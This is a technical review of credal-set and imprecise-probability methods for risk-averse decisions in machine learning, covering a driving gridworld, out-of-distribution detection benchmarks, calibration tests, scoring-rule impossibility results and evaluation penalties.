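In the driving task, a car crosses a small grid to reach a goal. The short route takes 8 steps and passes through three hazard cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so about 27% of drives on this route end in a crash. The safe detour takes 26 steps. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward, a crash subtracts 8 and ends the drive, and reaching the goal adds 40. The short route has an expected reward of 20.4, compared with 14 for the detour.

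The car plans its route from recorded data, which contain 1,000 visits to each safe cell but only k visits to each hazard cell. If none of those k visits ended in a crash, the estimated crash probability is 0. This is quite likely for small k. A cell with a 10% crash probability goes eight visits without a crash 43% of the time. The credal set for such a cell runs from 0 to

1 − α^(1/k).

At α = 0.15, the upper probability is 0.85 after one visit, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty.

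The researchers compared three agents for values of k from 1 to 50. The first maximised expected reward under the estimated probabilities and almost always took the short route. The second used the same estimates but minimised the CVaR of the worst 10% of drives. It drove into the hazard when k was small and took the detour once the data contained enough crashes. The third, the credal agent, took the detour at every k and never crashed.

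On a larger map, the short route crossed twelve hazard cells, and about 13% of drives along it ended in a crash. The agent that minimised CVaR with the estimated probabilities took this route until there were more than 67 visits per hazard cell, and was safe only from 167 visits per cell. The credal agent was again safe from the first visit.

This safety reduced the expected reward by 31% on the small map and 3% on the large one. The reduction on the small map is large partly because the penalty for a crash is only 8. If the penalty were more than about 32, the detour would also have the higher expected reward.

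The task is also very simple. The map is known and the car always moves as intended. The agents count crashes in each cell, so the task doesn't test embeddings. The detour is the right choice for a risk-averse agent at every k, so an agent that avoided hazard cells without any calculation would do just as well. A harder test would include a safe but rarely visited shortcut, to see whether the agent starts using it as data accumulate.

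The credal agent also needs enough data on the detour to judge it safe. With 1,000 visits to each safe cell, the worst-case probability of a crash on the detour is under 5%. With eight crash-free visits per cell, that probability would be above 99%.

The earlier paper *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) combined the same two kinds of caution without credal sets. It put a prior over possible environments and minimised CVaR across them, which protects against both randomness and ignorance of the environment. This method needs a prior, while the credal agent needs a value for α.

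### Unfamiliar images that look familiar to the network

CreWare measures distance between embeddings, so it can detect that an image is unusual only if the network's embedding reflects it. A network learns to keep the features that separate its classes, and training does little to preserve others. If all its training images come from one kind of microscope, for example, features that distinguish microscope images from other pictures don't help it classify.

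Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, found that such networks compress their embeddings so much that very different images can land close to the training examples. They tested eight specialised datasets, including PathMNIST, with a score based on the distance to the nearest training embeddings. When set to catch 95% of images from other domains, the score also flagged 35% of familiar images. For new classes within the same domain, such as a tissue type missing from the training data, the corresponding figure was 70%. Also training the network to preserve more general visual features helped with images from other domains.

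CreWare rescales the embeddings before comparing them, and it separated blood cells from other medical images well, so this failure is not inevitable. But if a dangerous case lands among familiar examples, the evidence is high and the credal set is narrow, so nothing triggers a cautious decision. The researchers list the dependence on embeddings as a limitation.

They also leave open whether the sets can have a formal guarantee. The value they used in the emergency room, α = 0.95, is strict. For a coin tossed many times, the interval at this level contains the true bias only about a quarter of the time. This figure overstates how often CreWare's sets contain the true probabilities, because its neighbouring examples are not repeated tosses of one coin. The network also trained on those examples, so it may have confidently assigned ambiguous ones to their labelled class.

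*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) argues that reliable decisions require a guarantee about the utility the decision-maker will actually obtain. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to such a guarantee by choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss over a conformal set of labels. But as with other conformal methods, a change of scanner or clinic can break the guarantee.

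## How the methods compare, and whether the tests measure the right thing

The seven cases build their credal sets from different evidence, so a wide set means something different in each:

| Case | Where the set comes from | What widens it | Cost | Guarantee | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive credal classifier | Counts combined with many priors | Few relevant examples, missing values | Close to that of naive Bayes | None on coverage | Every class that no other class dominates |
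| Interval neural networks | Disagreement between networks, or bounds that each network outputs | Differences between training runs, or in how much they focus on hard examples | 5 to 20 networks | None | One class |
| Relative likelihood | Models that fit nearly as well as the best one | A lower threshold α | 10 to 20 networks, or one with decalibration | A confidence level, for simple models only | Usually the best model's class |
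| Credal labels (POCC) | Two heads, trained on the best and worst case of each label | Annotators who disagree | One network | A bound on the midpoint's error, if the labels contain the truth | The midpoint's class, or rejection if the heads differ |
| Conformal sets | All distributions within some distance of a prediction | Large errors on held-out examples | One network, plus examples with many votes | Coverage at a chosen rate, on average over similar inputs | A set of labels |
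| Language models | Predictions of five adapters | Adapters that disagree | Five adapters, plus a slow search for free text | None | An answer only if it dominates |
| CreWare | Labels of similar training examples | Few similar examples | One network, plus stored embeddings | None | The forecast or action with the smallest worst-case excess loss |

Only the naive credal classifier and CreWare calculate the width from the number of training examples that resemble the input.

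Researchers have tested the seven methods on data ranging from medical records to trivia questions, so no single score ranks them all. Most of the tests that several methods share involve image classifiers, and the most common is out-of-distribution detection.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

Löhr and colleagues trained the methods on CIFAR-10 and used the entropy difference to separate its test images from images in other datasets. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* repeated the test in 2026 with newer methods and with ensembles of ten networks instead of 20. SVHN shows house numbers, Places365 shows scenes, and CIFAR-100 shows objects and animals from other classes. The table gives the AUROC:

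| | SVHN, 2025 | Places365, 2025 | CIFAR-100, 2025 | SVHN, 2026 | Places365, 2026 | CIFAR-100, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credal wrapper | 0.957 | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.971 | 0.920 | 0.918 |
| Credal ensembling, nothing discarded | 0.955 | 0.913 | 0.914 | 0.970 | 0.919 | 0.917 |
| Credal Bayesian deep learning | 0.907 | 0.885 | 0.880 | 0.892 | 0.872 | 0.867 |
| Credal deep ensembles | 0.943 | 0.918 | 0.912 | – | – | – |
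| Relative likelihood, α = 1 | 0.948 | 0.918 | 0.916 | – | – | – |
| Relative likelihood, α = 0.95 | 0.917 | 0.910 | 0.901 | 0.969 | 0.917 | 0.913 |
| CreDRO | – | – | – | 0.972 | 0.920 | 0.918 |
| Decalibration, α = 0.95 | – | – | – | 0.911 | 0.871 | 0.859 |
| CreWare, α = 0.95 | – | – | – | 0.980 | 0.941 | 0.931 |

CreWare has the highest score on every dataset in the 2026 comparison. The differences among the other methods are mostly too small to matter. The credal wrapper, credal ensembling and CreDRO are within 0.002 of each other there, although they use different sets and CreDRO trains its networks differently. But relative likelihood's score on SVHN at α = 0.95 was 0.917 in one paper and 0.969 in the other, so the implementation can evidently matter more than the choice among these methods.

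The ranking also depends heavily on the training data. When the 2026 researchers trained on blood cells instead, most methods did worse than guessing on several datasets. Against breast ultrasound images, the AUROC was 0.025 for the credal wrapper, 0.024 for CreDRO and 0.095 for decalibration, compared with 0.983 for CreWare. Presumably nearly all the networks confidently assigned the ultrasound images to the same type of blood cell, so the credal sets showed almost no disagreement.

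### Better coverage, worse detection

The relative-likelihood results contain a conflict. Lowering α makes the sets more likely to contain the true distribution, but it makes detection worse:

| α | Coverage on CIFAR-10 | AUROC against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.948 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.906 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.862 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.739 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.582 |

At α = 0.2, detection is only slightly better than guessing. Löhr and colleagues explain that a low threshold admits poorly fitting models, which disagree even about familiar images. The sets for familiar images then become nearly as wide as those for unfamiliar ones. At α = 0, every set contains all possible distributions, so coverage is perfect and the AUROC is 0.5.

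The opposite combination also occurs. Credal ensembling had a coverage of 0 on CIFAR-10 but an AUROC of 0.955 against SVHN. Even after discarding 18 of its 20 networks, it still reached 0.921 from the disagreement between the remaining two. (With only one network left, the sets have no width and the score falls to 0.5.)

Both results are possible because the AUROC depends only on ranking. Making every interval a hundred times narrower could ruin coverage without changing the AUROC. Detection can therefore show that the sets widen on the right images, but not that they are wide enough.

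This affects how researchers set up their methods. The 2026 comparison ran decalibration and relative likelihood at α = 0.95 because the researchers believed that value was best for detection, although α = 1 had done better for relative likelihood in 2025. Someone who needs trustworthy bounds would choose a much lower α and would learn little from a ranking of methods tuned for detection.

### Is detection the right test?

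*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* acknowledges a more basic objection by Li and colleagues (2025). The epistemic uncertainty of an ensemble or a Bayesian network concerns the label, whereas out-of-distribution detection is meant to identify inputs from another source. For example, CIFAR-100 contains pickup trucks, which CIFAR-10 leaves out. A network trained on CIFAR-10 that confidently calls a pickup a truck has given a sensible answer, but its confidence lowers the detection score. For an image of a house number, none of the CIFAR-10 classes is correct, so there is no true label distribution that a credal set could contain.

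One practical reply is that researchers need a substitute for coverage because they can't measure it on most datasets. In the *probly* benchmark, Hofman and colleagues add that the standard example of ignorance is an input from a source the classifier has never seen. That seems right for house numbers but not for pickup trucks.

The 2026 researchers don't claim to resolve the issue, but they point out that CreWare compares each input with the training data, so its sets should widen when an input is unfamiliar. This makes detection a fairer test for CreWare than for ensembles. But CreWare's total evidence already measures familiarity, so a user could detect unfamiliar images with that alone, without building a credal set. The detection tables compare CreWare only with other credal methods, so they don't show what the set adds beyond total evidence.

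Active learning, in which the classifier chooses which examples people label next, is closer to the definition of epistemic uncertainty, because its purpose is to find where more data would help. Hofman and colleagues tested it on two tabular datasets, starting with 1,000 labelled examples and adding 1,000 in each of ten rounds. No uncertainty method beat an ordinary network that requested the examples with the smallest gap between its two highest probabilities. Most didn't even beat one that received random examples. The best performers were calibration methods, which adjust a single distribution and don't represent epistemic uncertainty.

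On CIFAR-10, credal ensembling, the credal wrapper and deep ensembles beat the ordinary network. They matched it even when they received random examples, so most of the advantage came from ensembles being more accurate. Total uncertainty was at least as useful as epistemic uncertainty on both kinds of data. Hofman and colleagues suggest that this is because aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where new labels are informative. They also note that the problem may be current estimates of epistemic uncertainty rather than the idea of using it.

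### A test that can only refute

*A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations* (Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more direct test that needs only one label per input. It uses a strict form of calibration, in which 70% of all photographs that get the prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for cat, dog and fox must be cats, 20% dogs and 10% foxes, and the same must hold for every other prediction.

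The true distributions are always calibrated in this sense. So if every credal set contains the true distribution for its input, some choice of one member from each set gives a calibrated predictor. If no choice does, at least one set doesn't contain the true distribution for its input.

The test has four steps:

1. Train an extra network that looks at each input and decides how to weight the ensemble's predictions. Its loss is a proper scoring rule, which is a score that is best on average for the true distribution.
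2. Measure the calibration error of the weighted predictions.
3. Find out how large this error could be by chance, by repeatedly drawing artificial labels from the weighted predictions themselves and measuring the error again.
4. Reject the credal sets if the real error is larger than nearly all the simulated ones.

An earlier test by Mortier and colleagues mixed the networks with the same weights for every input, so it could reject good sets. Suppose one network is right about photographs taken by day and another about photographs taken at night. The sets always contain the true probabilities, but there may be no fixed mixture of the two networks that is calibrated. Letting the weights depend on the input solves this problem.

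Passing the test doesn't show that the credal sets contain the true probabilities. Suppose half of the photographs show cats and half show dogs, and anyone can tell which is which. A classifier that gives every photograph a 0.5 probability of being a cat is perfectly calibrated, since half of them are cats. So credal sets from 0.4 to 0.6 would pass, although the true probability is 0 or 1 for every photograph. A set of all possible distributions would pass on any dataset. Jürgens and colleagues therefore treat calibration only as a necessary condition.

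A conformal set with a 90% target may miss the truth for 10% of inputs, so the test could reject it even though it meets its target. The test might also reject a set because the extra network failed to find good weights that exist. It is still useful because it can expose bad sets with ordinary labels, especially alongside a measure of width that keeps very wide sets from scoring well just because they are wide.

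### Entropy difference or distance

Detection also depends on how researchers turn a set of probabilities into one number. Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker (2022) criticised one such number, the entropy difference, because its meaning is unclear and because it falls when a set moves towards equal probabilities, even if every interval keeps its length.

González-García and colleagues replace entropy with distances. Their measure of epistemic uncertainty is half the largest distance between any two distributions in the set. For total uncertainty, they find the largest distance from any distribution in the set to certainty about each class, then take the smallest of these values across classes. With the total variation distance, this equals one minus the highest lower probability of any class, so it is low only if every distribution in the set gives the same class a high probability.

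The two approaches can rank sets in opposite orders, as two intervals for the probability of "cat" (with "dog" as the only other class) show:

| Interval for "cat" | Entropy difference | Half the largest distance | Total uncertainty by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.12 bits | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 to 1 | 0.29 bits | 0.025 | 0.05 |

The first interval is eight times as wide as the second and leaves open which animal is more likely, while the second leaves no doubt that it is a cat. Yet the entropy difference is more than twice as large for the second, because entropy changes faster near certainty than near equal probabilities.

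The distance is also easier to compute. For a convex-hull set, the two most distant members are always among the listed distributions, so 20 networks require only 190 comparisons. The largest entropy can lie inside the set, as it does at 0.5 for the first interval, so finding it takes an iterative search. Löhr and colleagues estimated that finding the largest and smallest entropies would take about 23 minutes per model for 20,000 images, or about 70 hours for their whole detection experiment.

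The entropy difference isn't always the worse choice, because the right measure depends on the decision that follows. Someone who insures against a rare disaster cares much more about whether its probability is 0 or 0.05 than about whether a coin's bias is 0.5 or 0.55, but total variation treats the two differences as equal.

Detection results don't settle the matter either. The 2026 comparison repeated its CIFAR-10 test with average interval width, which doesn't change when a set moves, in place of the entropy difference. The AUROC fell slightly for most of the ensembles and for CreWare. For the credal wrapper against SVHN, it fell from 0.971 to 0.955. For decalibration it rose on every dataset, for example from 0.911 to 0.942 against SVHN, probably because decalibration's intervals are widest around 0.5, where the entropy difference is close to zero. An image whose predicted probability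 is split evenly between two classes can therefore appear to have almost no epistemic uncertainty when it is measured by the entropy difference.

### Why a loss function can't simply reward honest sets

No ordinary scoring rule makes an honest credal set the uniquely best report, so a network can't be trained to give honest sets simply by minimizing such a loss. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2012) proved an impossibility result for sets, and others have since proved related ones. Scoring rules that make honesty the best report do exist for single probabilities, and are called proper. Under the logarithmic loss, for instance, a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 60% expects the lowest loss from saying 60%.

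Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of rain is between 0.5 and 0.7, and some score rewards honesty for everyone, including people who have a single probability in mind. Someone sure that the chance is 0.5 must then expect a better score from reporting "0.5" than from reporting "0.5 to 0.7", and the same holds for every other value in the range. So whichever value in the range is the actual chance of rain, reporting that value has a better expected score than reporting the honest range.

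A cautious forecaster would therefore give a single number. Under the logarithmic loss, a report of 0.5 has a loss of exactly 1 bit whether or not it rains, and every other report has a higher expected loss if the chance of rain is 0.5. A forecaster who doesn't know the chance then gives the same report as one who knows that it is 0.5.

In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) avoid this problem by involving the person who will use the forecast. This user first tells the forecaster how they will turn a set into a decision, for example by averaging its members or assuming the worst case. The forecaster can then apply the same rule to their own beliefs, so they are no longer undecided.

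If the user announces a single rule, the forecaster can manipulate the report. For example, if the user always takes the middle of the range, "0.6", "0.5 to 0.7" and "0.4 to 0.8" all lead to the same decision and score. Singh and colleagues therefore have the user announce only the probabilities of using various rules. In a simplified version, a coin toss after the report decides whether the user scores the lower or the upper end of the range. The forecaster judges the lower end by their lowest probability and the upper end by their highest, so a forecaster whose probabilities run from 0.5 to 0.7 does best by reporting exactly that range.

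This works for a forecaster who already has a range in mind and accepts the announced rules. A network has no range before training and has to learn one from the data. If a loss scored both ends of that range against the same labels, both would move towards the observed frequency and the range would collapse, much as the two bounds in credal deep ensembles did when every example counted as hard.

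Second-order distributions have a related problem, which Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman examined in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022). Neither of the two simple ways to score such a distribution against a label rewards a network for showing how much it doesn't know. One averages the distribution's members and scores the result, so a uniform distribution over all biases of a coin gets the same score as certainty that the coin is fair. The other scores each member and averages the scores. For the usual losses, concentrating everything on the average then scores at least as well as any spread, so training favours a distribution with no epistemic uncertainty. The *probly* benchmark results fit this criticism. Evidential networks, which learn second-order distributions by minimising a loss, consistently did worse than a single ordinary network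 at selective prediction on ImageNet, and were among the worst at detecting very different images.

If the loss doesn't reward the right width for the credal set, something else has to set it. This is why so many credal methods have a setting that the data can't determine, such as the strength s in Walley's model, the fraction δ in credal deep ensembles, the threshold α or the choice of adapters.

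### One calibrated distribution with a reject threshold

A simpler system would apply Chow's reject rule to a single well-calibrated distribution. Credal sets improved little on a single network in selective prediction on ImageNet. They also improved little on averaged predictions, both in free-text tests of language models and for conformal label sets.

The best evidence for credal sets comes from the naive credal classifier, which picked out a few cases where naive Bayes was over 90% confident but right only 54% of the time. Better calibration would not find these cases, because calibration usually adjusts all predictions with the same probability in the same way. Finding them takes additional information, in this case how few examples the probability is based on.

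Hofman and colleagues found similar evidence for neural networks. On ImageNet, relative-likelihood ensembles and deep ensembles clearly beat a single network at detecting images of textures and of plants and animals from a nature photography site. But as in selective prediction, the top methods included both credal sets and second-order distributions, so having information from several networks seems to matter more than how it is represented.

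Manchingal and colleagues designed their unified evaluation framework for comparisons of this kind. It converts every prediction to a credal set and gives it a penalty, where lower is better:

penalty = −ln(upper probability of the true class) + λ × non-specificity.

The first part measures how far the true class is from the closest member of the set. Non-specificity measures how imprecise the set is. It equals the interval's width times ln 2 for two classes, and zero for a single distribution. The user chooses λ. Manchingal and colleagues suggest a low value for classifying crop diseases, where the system can abstain, and a high one for a driverless car, which has to act.

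They scored an ensemble of 15 networks both as a credal set and as an average. With λ = 1, the average did better on all three datasets:

| | Credal set: distance part | Credal set: non-specificity | Credal set: penalty at λ = 1 | Average: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.070 | 0.020 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.385 | 0.415 | 0.195 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.019 | 3.182 | 3.201 | 1.062 |

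With a smaller λ, the result reverses, and the credal set has the lower penalty if λ is below about 0.27 on MNIST, 0.43 on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on CIFAR-100. The networks and their predictions are the same in both columns, so whether the set does better than the average depends entirely on λ.

The choice of λ can also favour poor classifiers. An evidential network with only 59% accuracy on CIFAR-10 came last of six at λ = 1, but at λ = 0.1 it ranked third, ahead of a random-set network with 93% accuracy. The evidential network's sets were so wide that they nearly always included a distribution close to the truth.

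The formula doesn't reward honest reporting of sets either, as one would expect from the impossibility results. For a coin known to be fair, the penalty for reporting exactly 0.5 is ln 2, or about 0.69, whichever side lands up. At λ = 1, the penalty for reporting an interval from 0.28 to 0.72 is about 0.63. The interval scores better even though there is no epistemic uncertainty. With two classes and λ below about 0.72, adding a small margin on both sides lowers the penalty for any prediction strictly between 0 and 1, however much is known.

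Utility-discounted accuracy depends on a similar choice. In *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) compared their rule-based classifier, FERL, with other credal classifiers on 30 tabular datasets. FERL scored 0.80 under u65 and 0.83 under u80, against 0.79 and 0.80 for the naive credal classifier. Its label sets contained the true class 92% of the time, compared with at most 82% for the others. But an ordinary classifier's score is its accuracy under both utilities, so one with an accuracy of 0.81 would score higher than FERL under u65 and lower under u80.

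A FERL rule can apply to an input partially. If it applies with strength 0.7, it distributes 0.7 among the classes and leaves 0.3 unassigned, as ignorance. After combining the rules, FERL keeps every class whose support trails the best class's by no more than the unassigned amount. If A has 0.45, B has 0.35, C has 0.05 and 0.15 is unassigned, it returns A and B. Combining another rule can shrink the unassigned amount but never increase it, even if the rule only repeats evidence already counted. In a deep tree with many overlapping rules, the unassigned amount would shrink towards zero for this reason alone, so Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez combine only the rules at the ends of the branches. How often FERL returns several classes therefore depends on which rules it combines as well as on how much evidence the data contain.
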